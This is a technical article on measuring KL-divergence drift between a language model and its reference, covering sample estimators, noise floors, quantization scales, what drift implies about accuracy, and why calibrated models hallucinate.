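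All three estimators assume that the model being measured produced the text. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, which documents a k3 function, warns that on text from any other source the result is still nonnegative but no longer estimates either KL. In the example, if the reference supplies the tokens, k3 averages 1.267 nats, above both the reverse KL of 0.368 and the forward KL of 0.511.

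### The Rao–Blackwellized estimator

The sample estimators use only the probability of the sampled token at each position, even though both models compute probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Amini and colleagues also sample answers from the model, but at each position they use all of these probabilities to calculate the exact KL between the two next-token distributions, then add up the values along the answer. Replacing a random quantity with its exact average wherever it can be calculated is called Rao–Blackwellization. The resulting estimate is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is no higher than k1's.

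The gain is clear for the two-token answer from the discussion of the chain rule, where the models differ on the second token only if the first is B. Its reverse sequence drift is 0.405 nats. k1 for the whole answer has a variance of 0.345. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate varies only with the first token the model generates. It is 0.368 after A and 0.736 after B, with a variance of 0.012.

The gains are smaller in practice. Amini and colleagues tested a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive movie reviews, sampling 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. The drift was 6.76 nats per continuation. With one sample per estimate, k1 had a standard deviation of 0.16 and the new estimator 0.11, about the same reduction as doubling the number of samples would give. k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, so it was far noisier and too low. Amini and colleagues attribute the low value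 to numerical instability in computing r, and the noise to negative reviews, which are likely under the reference model but rare under the fine-tuned one.

This method takes little extra computation, because generating the text already requires the full distribution at every position. But it needs the full distributions from both models, so it doesn't work with services that return only a few probabilities. When both are available, it is the best default for measuring reverse drift on generated answers.

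### Good estimates and wrong gradients

An accurate estimate of the KL can still give a wrong gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model's weights. The formula for reverse KL uses the model's probabilities twice, inside the logarithm and to average over outcomes. When software differentiates an estimate computed from samples, it treats those samples as fixed, so it accounts for the change inside the logarithm but not for the change in how often the model produces each outcome.

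In the two-token example, let p be the probability of the first token. At p = 0.9, the true KL rises at a rate of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197 per unit of p. Differentiating each estimator and averaging gives 0 for k1, 2.197 for k2 and 4.444 for k3. Only k2 has the correct gradient, even though its estimate of the KL is biased. k1 is unbiased but doesn't pull the model toward the reference. k3 gives the gradient of the forward KL, which *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* proves in general. The same paper shows that adding up correct gradients for separate tokens still gives an incomplete gradient for a whole answer, because the sum ignores how each token changes the ones that follow.

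One standard remedy is to subtract k1 from the reward, treating it as a fixed number. This gives the correct gradient on average when the model trains on its own current output. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared four arrangements by training two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on mathematics. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and also with k3 in the loss (the quantity that training minimizes), despite the latter's biased gradient. It was unstable with k1 in the loss and collapsed with k3 in the reward. Putting k1 in the reward also gave better results on the training task and on others.

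The same nominal KL penalty can have very different effects in different software, so for a report on a trained model, the drift has to be measured on the finished model rather than inferred from the strength of the penalty.

### Averages and percentiles

Per-token drift is very unevenly distributed. The 8-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B in the blog post had a mean drift of 0.0139 nats and a median of 0.0006. Its 95th percentile was 0.0045, so the mean was higher than the value at more than 95 percent of positions. The largest value, 21.2 nats, accounts for roughly 5 percent of the mean, even though the average covers about 33,000 positions.

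The choice of statistic can also reverse a ranking. Of two 6-bit copies, one had the lower mean (0.0287 against 0.0296) and the other had the lower median (0.0019 against 0.0020). The maximum did little to distinguish the six copies, since it was between 21 and 27 nats for all of them. The 99th percentile separated them much better, rising from 0.03 for the 8-bit copy to 1.13 for the worst 4-bit one. The upper percentiles are worth checking when factual accuracy matters, because a wrong date or name may depend on a single token.

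When answers differ in length, one can average drift over all tokens, or average it within each answer and then across answers. Suppose a 10-token answer drifts by 0.1 nats per token and a 990-token answer by 0.01. Pooling the tokens gives 0.011, and averaging the two answers gives 0.055. Pooling gives longer answers more weight, so researchers should report which method they used.

Close comparisons also need an error bar. llama.cpp prints one that assumes the per-token values follow a bell curve. It is probably too narrow, since the values are highly skewed and neighboring tokens share most of their context. A paired bootstrap is safer. It draws whole documents at random with replacement, recomputes the difference between two copies on that sample, and repeats this many times to measure how much the difference varies.

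### The noise floor

Before measuring drift, one should compute the KL divergence between two runs of the reference model. If both runs use the same software and settings, the result should be exactly zero, and any other value indicates an error such as the tokenization problem described above. If the software or settings differ, the same weights can produce slightly different probabilities, and drift smaller than the resulting divergence can't be reliably detected.

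The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why identical requests to a public service can therefore get different answers even with no random sampling. The server processes requests in batches, and batch size can change the order of additions, so one user's result can depend on how many other people are using the service.

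*How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) measured the floor, the KL between two runs of the same model, for Qwen3-8B on 256 texts of 768 tokens. It was 0.17 to 0.22 nats per text, or 0.0002 to 0.0003 per token, whenever the order of additions differed. Runs that used the same kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor) were identical to the last bit. With the kernels fixed, changing the batch size had almost no effect. Special kernels can remove the variation on a busy server, but in one test they cut its throughput to 55 percent of normal.

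The number format matters even more. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* compared two ways of running the same weights, using one model and one text. The mean KL between them was about 10⁻¹⁰ in 32-bit arithmetic and, in the two common 16-bit formats, 2 × 10⁻⁵ (FP16) and 10⁻³ (BF16). By comparison, llama.cpp's figure for 8-bit LLaMA 3 8B is 0.0014. In llama.cpp's measurement, rounding the stored reference outputs to save space was enough to give the uncompressed model a KL of 0.0006 from itself.

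Like drift, this noise is concentrated in a few tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) repeated the same computations 50 times and found that about 90 percent of token probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percent, while roughly 1 percent varied by as much as 5 percent. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that switching to a different program for running the model also shifts the probabilities, even where the most likely token stays the same. The safest approach is to run both models with the same program on the same hardware. If that isn't possible, the reference model should be run under both setups, and the KL between those two runs should be reported as the noise floor.

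### When KL breaks down, and two alternatives

Like shortened token lists, top-p sampling introduces exact zeros that can make KL infinite. Many systems use this method, which discards the least likely tokens before drawing one, and two models will often discard different tokens. Drift should therefore be computed from the full distributions, before any filtering.

KL can also be unstable when predictions are nearly certain. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 0.99 and the model gives it 0.001, with the rest of each distribution on one other token. The forward KL is 6.8 nats. If the model gives the token one in a billion instead, the KL rises to 20.5 nats, although the model almost never produces the token in either case. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) reports a related problem with using KL to test whether a model's written reasoning determines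 its answer. For a model trained to repair code, the KL depended strongly on how confident the answers were, but didn't steadily rise or fall with confidence.

Two other measures avoid infinite values. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M:

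JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence are both symmetric, with maximum values of 1 and ln 2 (0.693 nats), respectively. The table compares four models with a reference at (0.5, 0.5).

| Model | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 0.010 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.102 | 0.400 |
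| (0.999, 0.001) | 0.685 | 2.76 | 0.212 | 0.499 |
| (1, 0) | 0.693 | infinite | 0.216 | 0.500 |

The last two models behave almost identically, and only forward KL shows a large difference between them. For small changes, Jensen–Shannon divergence is about a quarter of the KL, so it adds little information. Total variation is easier to interpret, because a value of 0.01 means that no outcome's probability has changed by more than one percentage point. Neither measure has KL's simple chain rule, so their per-token values don't add up to the value for a whole answer, which makes KL more convenient for whole answers. Total variation is still useful alongside KL for single predictions.

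### Published scales

llama.cpp's documentation gives figures for judging whether a KL value is large. It lists mean KL in nats per token for two models on the same Wikipedia test set, in formats that store each weight in progressively fewer bits.

| Format | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (q8_0) | 0.0004 | 0.0014 |
| 6-bit (q6_K) | 0.0021 | 0.0055 |
| 4-bit (q4_K_M) | 0.0127 | 0.0313 |
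| 2-bit (q2_K) | 0.109 | 0.445 |

The same quantization format gives LLaMA 3 two to four times the KL divergence it gives LLaMA 2, so a threshold that suits one model may not suit another. The blog post's rough scale puts a well-made 6-bit copy at 0.001 to 0.005 nats, but its own measurements on Wikipedia text gave 0.029 nats for Qwen3.6-27B.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of comparisons, using 10,000 short texts. It reports KL divergence in bits per byte of text. Late in pretraining, versions of a model saved 1,000 steps apart differed by 0.01 to 0.05, and models trained from different random starting points differed by about 0.1. The median divergence between a model and its modified version was 0.40 for fine-tuning, 0.44 for 8-bit quantization, and 0.49 for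 4-bit quantization. Between models of different types, the median was 2.2.

These values can't be compared with KLs computed token by token, even after converting the units. At around four bytes per token, 0.44 bits per byte is about 1.2 nats per token, hundreds of times llama.cpp's figures for 8-bit copies. Kishino and colleagues take the log-ratio of the probabilities that two models give to each whole text, rather than comparing next-token distributions, and use half its variance across texts to approximate the KL. Like k2, this works best when the log-ratios are small, but a value of 0.44 implies that they typically vary by about 24 nats from text to text. The scale is still useful for ordering comparisons made in the same way.

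### What a drift report must state

The right-hand column fills in the list for one of the 6-bit copies in *Measuring model quantisation quality with KL divergence*.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and reference, with versions and number formats | 6-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B from mlx-community, against the BF16 original |
| Direction | KL(reference‖model) |
| Text, and who wrote it | WikiText-2 test set, written by neither model |
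| Context length, formatting and positions scored | 2,048-token passages of raw text, second half of each |
| Exact, truncated or sampled; if sampled, the estimator, number of answers and sampling settings | Top 256 tokens plus one "other" outcome, which read about 4 percent low in a test on a 4-bit copy |
| Unit and method of averaging | Nats per token, averaged over all scored tokens |
| Mean | 0.0287 |
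| Median and upper percentiles | Median 0.0020, 95th percentile 0.016, 99th percentile 0.108 |
| Error bar | None given |
| Noise floor | Zero for the reference against itself in the same software; none given for other setups |
| Software and hardware | mlx-kld on an Apple M5 Max |

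## What a drift number does and does not imply about accuracy

The sequence drift between a model and its reference limits how much their accuracies can differ. This limit can be tight for very short answers, but for long ones it usually allows any accuracy. The drift never shows which of the two models is more accurate.

### The range of accuracies that a drift allows

Take one question and sort every possible answer into right and wrong. The reference answers correctly with probability α, and the model with probability a. Ignoring everything except the grade leaves two biased coins, and the KL divergence between them is

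kl(a‖α) = a ln(a/α) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − α)).

By the chain rule, the reverse sequence drift is the sum of this coin term and two others:

drift = kl(a‖α) + a × KL(right answers) + (1 − a) × KL(wrong answers).

KL(right answers) compares how the two models divide their probability among the right answers, after rescaling so that each model's probabilities for those answers sum to one. KL(wrong answers) does the same for the wrong answers. No term can be negative, so kl(a‖α) is never larger than the drift. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, under which sorting or merging outcomes never increases the KL divergence between two distributions.

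The same limit applies to accuracy and drift averaged over a benchmark's questions. We can treat each question and its answer as a single outcome. Both models get the same questions, so the choice of question adds nothing to the divergence.

For a reference with an accuracy of 60 percent, solving the inequality for a gives these ranges:

| Sequence drift (nats) | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
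|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 58% | 62% |
| 0.01 | 53% | 67% |
| 0.05 | 44% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 12% | over 99% |
| 0.92 | 0% | 100% |

A model can reach either end of each range. It reaches 75 percent accuracy with a drift of 0.05 nats if it scales up the reference's probabilities for all the right answers by one factor and scales down those for all the wrong answers by another. The last two terms of the sum are then zero. Narrowing the range therefore requires information beyond the drift, since a drift of 0.05 nats is equally consistent with a gain of 15 points and a loss of 16.

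Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler and slightly looser limit that doesn't require the reference's accuracy:

|a − α| ≤ √(drift / 2).

Pinsker's inequality limits how far a model's accuracy can differ from the reference model's at a given KL divergence, whether forward or reverse. At 0.05 nats, accuracy can be up to 15.8 percentage points higher or lower. The limit scales with the square root of the divergence, so cutting the divergence to a hundredth cuts the limit only to a tenth.

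Near-zero sequence drift is good evidence that accuracy has barely changed. If a model answers multiple-choice questions with a single letter and the drift is 0.001 nats, accuracy can change by at most about 2.2 percentage points.

This guarantee covers answers drawn at random from the two distributions, but many benchmark runs take the most likely token at every step. Suppose the reference assigns probability 0.501 to the right letter and 0.499 to a wrong one, and the model reverses these probabilities. The drift is 0.000008 nats, but when each picks its most likely letter, the reference is always right and the model is always wrong. The guarantee also requires drift to be measured on answers that one of the two models wrote, so a KL averaged over Wikipedia articles puts no limit on accuracy.

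### Why the limit fails for long answers

Developers usually report drift per token, but the limit on how far accuracy can move depends on the total drift over the answer. At 0.02 nats per token, a 300-token answer has a total drift of 6 nats. If the reference model is 60 percent accurate, a total of 0.92 nats is enough to allow any accuracy from 0 to 100 percent. A 300-token answer reaches that total at about 0.003 nats per token.

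Even a KL divergence as small as numerical noise can be too large to put a useful limit on accuracy. The noise floor for Qwen3-8B is about 0.2 nats. If a generated answer drifted by that much, accuracy could be anywhere from 29 to 88 percent, though nobody expects rounding errors to have such an effect. This range assumes the worst case, in which all of the divergence comes from changing right answers to wrong ones or the reverse, whereas most real drift probably affects wording.

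The inequality is more informative when used in the other direction, to calculate the minimum drift that a known change in accuracy requires. For DeepSeek-AI's gain on AIME, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, the coin formula gives a minimum reverse drift of 0.96 nats per answer. Over a 5,000-token answer, that would be 0.0002 nats per token, about the same as the noise in the Qwen3-8B runs, so a very large gain in accuracy could in principle be undetectable in a per-token average.

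*Sparse but Critical* found that reinforcement learning left most token positions almost unchanged, then tested whether the few changed positions mattered. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices as the base model wrote solutions progressively recovered the gains from training. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's solutions brought performance back down to the base level. Drift averaged over all tokens is a poor guide to accuracy when a few tokens decide whether an answer is right.

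### The price of truth

A model that is always right must have drifted from a reference that is sometimes wrong, and the minimum drift has a simple formula. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) prove the formula in *THINKSAFE* for a filter that accepts safe answers, but the proof works for any division of answers into two groups.

Let ref⁺ be the reference restricted to right answers, so that ref⁺(y) = ref(y)/α for every right answer y. Let r be any model that gives only right answers. For each answer that r can produce,

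ln( r(y) / ref(y) ) = ln( r(y) / (α × ref⁺(y)) ) = −ln α + ln( r(y) / ref⁺(y) ).

Averaging over the answers of r gives

KL(r‖ref) = −ln α + KL(r‖ref⁺).

The last term is zero when r equals ref⁺ and positive otherwise, so the closest always-right model is the reference with its wrong answers removed. Its reverse KL is −ln α. The same argument with "right" and "wrong" swapped gives −ln(1 − α) for the closest always-wrong model.

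| Reference's accuracy | Closest always-right model (nats) | Closest always-wrong model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 5% | 3.00 | 0.05 |

When the reference model is right more than half the time, the closest always-right model has less drift than any always-wrong one. Below 50 percent, the order reverses. Suppose the reference correctly answers a question about a popular misconception only 20 percent of the time. A model that always repeats the misconception can have a drift of 0.22 nats, while any always-right model has a drift of at least 1.61 nats.

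Even when averaged over a benchmark, lower drift doesn't imply higher accuracy. Suppose the reference is right 95 percent of the time on half of the questions and 20 percent of the time on the other half, for an overall accuracy of 57.5 percent. A perfect model has an average drift of at least 0.83 nats. A model that is always right on the first half and always wrong on the second can have an average drift of only 0.14 nats, with an accuracy of 50 percent. Choosing the model with lower drift would then select the second model, which is less accurate than the reference.

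The minimum divergence needed for fully accurate answers also rises with the number of claims in each answer. If each of the 20 claims in a biography has an independent 90 percent chance of being true, the reference model writes an error-free biography only 12 percent of the time. A model that writes only error-free biographies must diverge from the reference by at least 2.1 nats, while one that always includes at least one error can diverge by as little as 0.13 nats.

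These are minimum values. A model that gives the same right answers in different words also has a positive KL(r‖ref⁺), which adds drift without affecting accuracy. For this reason, Lee and colleagues train a model on its own filtered answers rather than an outside teacher's. They add that the KL of the training data doesn't by itself determine how well the trained model performs.

Forward KL penalizes truthful models even more heavily, because it averages over the reference's answers. Almost every reference model gives some false answers a positive probability, so a model that gives them all zero probability has an infinite forward KL. If the model gives them small but positive probabilities, its forward KL is finite and grows as those probabilities shrink. With a reference accuracy of 60 percent, a model that is wrong once in a thousand answers has a forward KL of at least 2.1 nats, and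 one that is wrong once in a million has at least 4.9.

### Must a well-fitted model make things up?

The argument so far assumes that the reference model makes mistakes. Even a better reference may make them, because a model can fit accurate text well and still produce falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under certain assumptions a model with well-calibrated probabilities must hallucinate at some minimum rate, even when its training text contains no errors.

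Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. It makes four main assumptions:

- Each training document contains at most one such fact, and the documents are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change.
- All the training documents are true, and the model writes without a prompt.
- False statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones.
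- After training, every statement absent from the data is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability of appearing in new text.

The minimum rate depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala define the monofact rate as the number of these facts divided by the number of training documents. It is a good estimate of the chance that the next document will contain a fact missing from the training data. This is because, if we remove a random training document, its fact is new to the remaining documents exactly when it appeared only once.

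Calibration here means that the model's probabilities are right on average. Group together all statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the average probability with which the statements occur in true text. Miscalibration is the total variation between the model's distribution and the one that these averages would give. With probability at least 1 − δ,

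hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

where n is the number of training documents and there are at least eˢ false statements for every true one. With a million documents, a million falsehoods per fact and δ = 0.01, the last two terms come to less than 0.01. If the monofact rate is 20 percent, a calibrated model will then hallucinate in at least 19 percent of its output.

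If 20 percent of new documents would contain unseen facts, a calibrated model must give unseen statements roughly 20 percent of its probability. The model has no way to distinguish the true ones, and almost all of them are false, so nearly all of that 20 percent goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala also describe a simple calibrated model that repeats memorized facts most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. It hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate, so the minimum hallucination rate can't be much higher in general.

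The theorem doesn't cover facts that follow from rules, such as 17 < 252,395, and it sets no minimum hallucination rate for facts that appear many times in the training data. Titles of books and articles usually appear in several places, so Kalai and Vempala attribute invented references to other causes, such as a model's limited capacity.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how hallucination varies with the monofact rate, using simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, hallucination rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to 50 percent. Miscalibration rose too, which may explain why hallucination stayed well below the monofact rate.

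In a later paper in *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) drop the assumption that the model is calibrated. They show that if a model gives any probability to unseen statements, nearly all of that probability almost certainly goes to falsehoods, so being miscalibrated isn't enough to avoid hallucination. In their version, a model can be sure of avoiding it only by never stating anything new. But they point out that a "fact" in this framework is just a statement that the source of the training data could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true.

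Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, reject the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which would make discovery practically impossible. They add a "frontier" of plausible candidates. If each candidate has a 50 percent chance of being true, a model that states them makes one discovery for every falsehood. At 10 percent, it makes one for every nine falsehoods. In experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models trained on data with more monofacts made more correct new predictions. The frontier seems to make the account of science more realistic, but it helps little with facts like someone's birthday or what they had for lunch, where nothing makes one unseen candidate more plausible than another.

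### Drift from a well-fitted model

Pretraining minimizes the forward KL from the training text, which tends to produce calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a short argument for this. If a model's high-probability statements have a larger or smaller total probability than they do in the training text, scaling their probabilities by one factor would lower the KL. Training therefore isn't finished until the totals match. Moving closer to the data this way removes the miscalibration term from the theorem and leaves a minimum hallucination rate close to the monofact rate.

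Miao and Kearns put KL into the inequality. They group statements by the model's confidence and compare how much probability the data and the model give to each group. They then use Pinsker's inequality to replace miscalibration with √(KL/2), plus a sampling term. A better fit by this measure raises the minimum hallucination rate. With a monofact rate of 30 percent, for example, the minimum is about 20 percent at a KL of 0.02 nats and about 30 percent at a KL of zero, ignoring the small terms.

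Their version is flawed because it takes the data's frequencies from the training sample. A model that only repeats its training statements, in the same proportions, has a KL of zero and never hallucinates. Taking the frequencies from fresh text removes this counterexample, since the memorizing model assigns no probability to new facts. The practical result doesn't depend on the formula. Miao and Kearns deliberately miscalibrated fine-tuned language models by repeating as little as 5 percent of the training examples, which reduced hallucination by up to 40 percent without a loss of accuracy.

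Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model that perfectly matched the distribution of true text would never produce a falsehood, but a finite training set doesn't contain enough information to achieve that match. This paper is the published version of the 2025 work, and both versions extend the theorem to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and one right one. If 20 percent of 100 million training examples were facts that appeared only once, a calibrated model would err on such questions at least 18 percent of the time.

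Calibrated base models hallucinate, but developers can train them not to. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a fixed database and a calculator that answers what it can look up or compute and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated, because ordinary text rarely contains so many refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning.

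A model with low drift from a well-fitted base model makes up facts about as often as the base model does. If the base model errs in 20 percent of its answers, any model within 0.005 nats of it errs in at least 16 percent.

Moving away from the base model is also more expensive than −ln α suggests, because no amount of reweighting tells a model which unseen birthday is correct. Declining to answer is the honest option. Suppose a base model that has never seen someone's birthday says "I don't know" 1 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of 365 dates with equal probability. The same formula gives the minimum reverse KL for three ways of behaving:

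| Behavior | Minimum drift (nats) |
|---|---|
| Always gives a wrong date | 0.01 |
| Always says "I don't know" | 4.61 |
| Always gives the correct date | 5.91 |

The model that always invents a date has almost no drift from the base model, while the model that always declines to answer has more than 300 times as much. The order would reverse if the reference model already declined to answer 90 percent of such questions. Always declining would then give a drift of 0.11 nats, and always inventing a date would give at least 2.30.

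## How fluent wrong answers get low drift

A model that always invents a birthday can have almost no drift if its reference model invents birthdays too. A wrong answer can also have low drift because the measure covers every word, including the many that state no facts.

### The cost of an opening word

Suppose someone asks when a little-known painter was born, and the true year is 1912. The reference model usually starts its answers with "Certainly" and gives no year a high probability. One model keeps the opening word but gives 1911 a probability of 90 percent. Another starts with "She" and gives 1912 a probability of 90 percent. Both models match the reference on every other token. The probabilities in the table are invented.

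| | Reference | Chatty, wrong model | Terse, right model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word: "Certainly" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| First word: "She" | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.99 |
| First word: other | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Year: 1912 (true) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Year: 1911 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Year: 1913 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Year: other | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Reverse KL, first word (nats) | | 0 | 3.6 |
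| Reverse KL, year (nats) | | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Sequence drift (nats) | | 0.86 | 4.4 |

The wrong year adds only 0.06 nats more drift than the right one, because the reference assigns the two years almost the same probability. Dropping "Certainly" adds about 60 times that difference. The wrong model therefore has about a fifth of the right model's drift. Forward KL ranks the two models the same way, with 1.1 nats for the wrong model and 6.0 for the right one.

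A better-informed reference doesn't necessarily fix this. If the reference gave 1912 a probability of 0.95, 1911 and 1913 0.02 each, and all other years together 0.01, the wrong model's drift would rise to 3.3 nats. The right model's would still be higher, at 3.6, nearly all of it from the opening word. A model that said "Certainly" and then gave the right year would have lower drift than both, so drift has no bias against true answers as such. It adds divergence in factual content and divergence in style into a single total.

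### Which words change when a model becomes an assistant

Real models often differ from their references mostly in style. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared a base model with an aligned model, one trained further to act as an assistant. The aligned model answered 1,000 questions, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the researchers checked where the base model ranked that token given the same prefix. The base model ranked it first 77.7 percent of the time and in the top three 92.2 percent of the time.

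Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. In one example, the key answer, "Chihuahua", was also the base model's first choice, as were most of the details about the breed's weight and length. The KL between the two models fell as the answer went on. Three pairs of seven-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

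This is good evidence that an assistant's drift from its base model comes largely from style. It doesn't show whether the shared facts were true, since both models can rank the same wrong fact first. The aligned model also generated all the text, so the base model predicted "Chihuahua" from a prefix that already contained an assistant's polite introduction.

Later work found the same pattern but a less clear division between style and substance. *Nudging* (2024) repeated the comparison with other models, including a 70-billion-parameter one, and found that base and aligned models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also found mainly stylistic changes, but some of them improved the answers. Words such as "To find" or "Therefore" led the model to work step by step and answer correctly more consistently.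 According to *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), a few tokens such as "Sure" are enough to steer a base model into the narrower range of continuations typical of aligned models. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that gains in reasoning may be less superficial than the earlier findings on alignment suggested.

Drift can reflect style more than correctness, even when the reference has the right answer. In *RLCSD*, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared a model with a copy of itself that had a verified solution in its prompt. They measured the absolute log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for each token in the original model's answers to mathematics problems. It averaged 0.263 on style tokens such as "Wait", "Therefore" and line breaks, and 0.083 on numerals, operators and mathematical symbols. The copy with the solution wrote shorter, more assertive answers,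 and this difference in style accounted for most of the gap between the two models. Low drift from such a reference may therefore mainly show that a model writes like one that has seen the answer.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had met the same problem in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, when they trained models to match a copy of themselves that had the solution. A few stylistic tokens had much higher KL than the mathematical ones and dominated the training. The researchers capped how much any one vocabulary entry could add to the divergence, which kept a small model's accuracy from collapsing. But *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) finds that the cap also changes the direction in which forward KL corrects the model.

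Other comparisons show the opposite pattern. In *Visual-OPSD* (2026), the reference is the same model with additional visual evidence in its prompt. In sample answers, the KL was concentrated on words such as "left", "statue" and "bench" and on numbers such as 141.7, while function words had almost none. The extra evidence changed the answer but had little effect on its phrasing.

*Imprinting* (2026) shows that training also affects which kinds of words drift. It compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, one trained to be "harm-accepting" and one "harm-avoiding", and counted the positions where their answers departed from what the base model would write. In the harm-avoiding version, function words diverged at 2.2 times the average rate and content words at 0.8 times. In the harm-accepting version, both diverged at about 1.4 times the average. Telling whether a given drift figure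 reflects style or content therefore requires looking at the tokens.

### Averages hide decisive tokens

Developers usually divide drift by the number of tokens, which favors long answers. If the chatty wrong answer about the painter has 60 tokens and the terse right one has 10, the wrong answer averages 0.014 nats per token and the right one averages 0.44.

*Sparse but Critical* measured how much can depend on a few tokens. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning methods that reward correct final answers. Even DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger changes, left more than 83 percent of token positions almost unchanged. SimpleRL, which keeps the model closer to the base, left more than 98 percent almost unchanged.

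To test the remaining positions, the researchers let one model write a solution but drew the next token from the other wherever the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models exceeded a threshold. The table gives the results for the 2024 AIME competition, counting only the swaps that changed a token.

| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Swaps per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
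|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.86% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

On the 2025 problems, swapping in 13 SimpleRL tokens per answer raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3 percent to above 14 percent, higher than SimpleRL's own 12.7 percent. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so no single token was responsible for the whole gain.

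Few of these tokens would look important to a reader. Where divergence was high, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 percent for SimpleRL. The base model's tokens were mostly sensible substitutes, and many meant the same thing to a human reader, yet they led to wrong solutions.

The experiment gives some support to measuring drift token by token, because the swapping rule used divergence to find the tokens that affected accuracy. But swapping at those positions raised accuracy in one direction and lowered it in the other, even though the divergence is the same both ways.

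All these results come from mathematics, where one word can redirect hundreds of later ones. Averaging should hide factual errors in the same way, since the truth of a factual answer often depends on a single name or date, but this is an inference. The tokens with low divergence were mostly numerals, operators and other parts of mathematical expressions, whereas the numeral in an answer about a birth year determines whether the answer is correct. Supervised fine-tuning also changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did, so a model trained on example answers may not have such a small set of decisive tokens.

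### Falsehoods learned from human text

If the reference model repeats a common misconception, another model can repeat it without increasing its KL divergence from the reference. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely under the text a model learned from. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects including health, law, conspiracy theories and superstitions.

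The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for a human participant. "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21 percent of the model's answers were both true and informative. Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17 percent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but uninformative answer, and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

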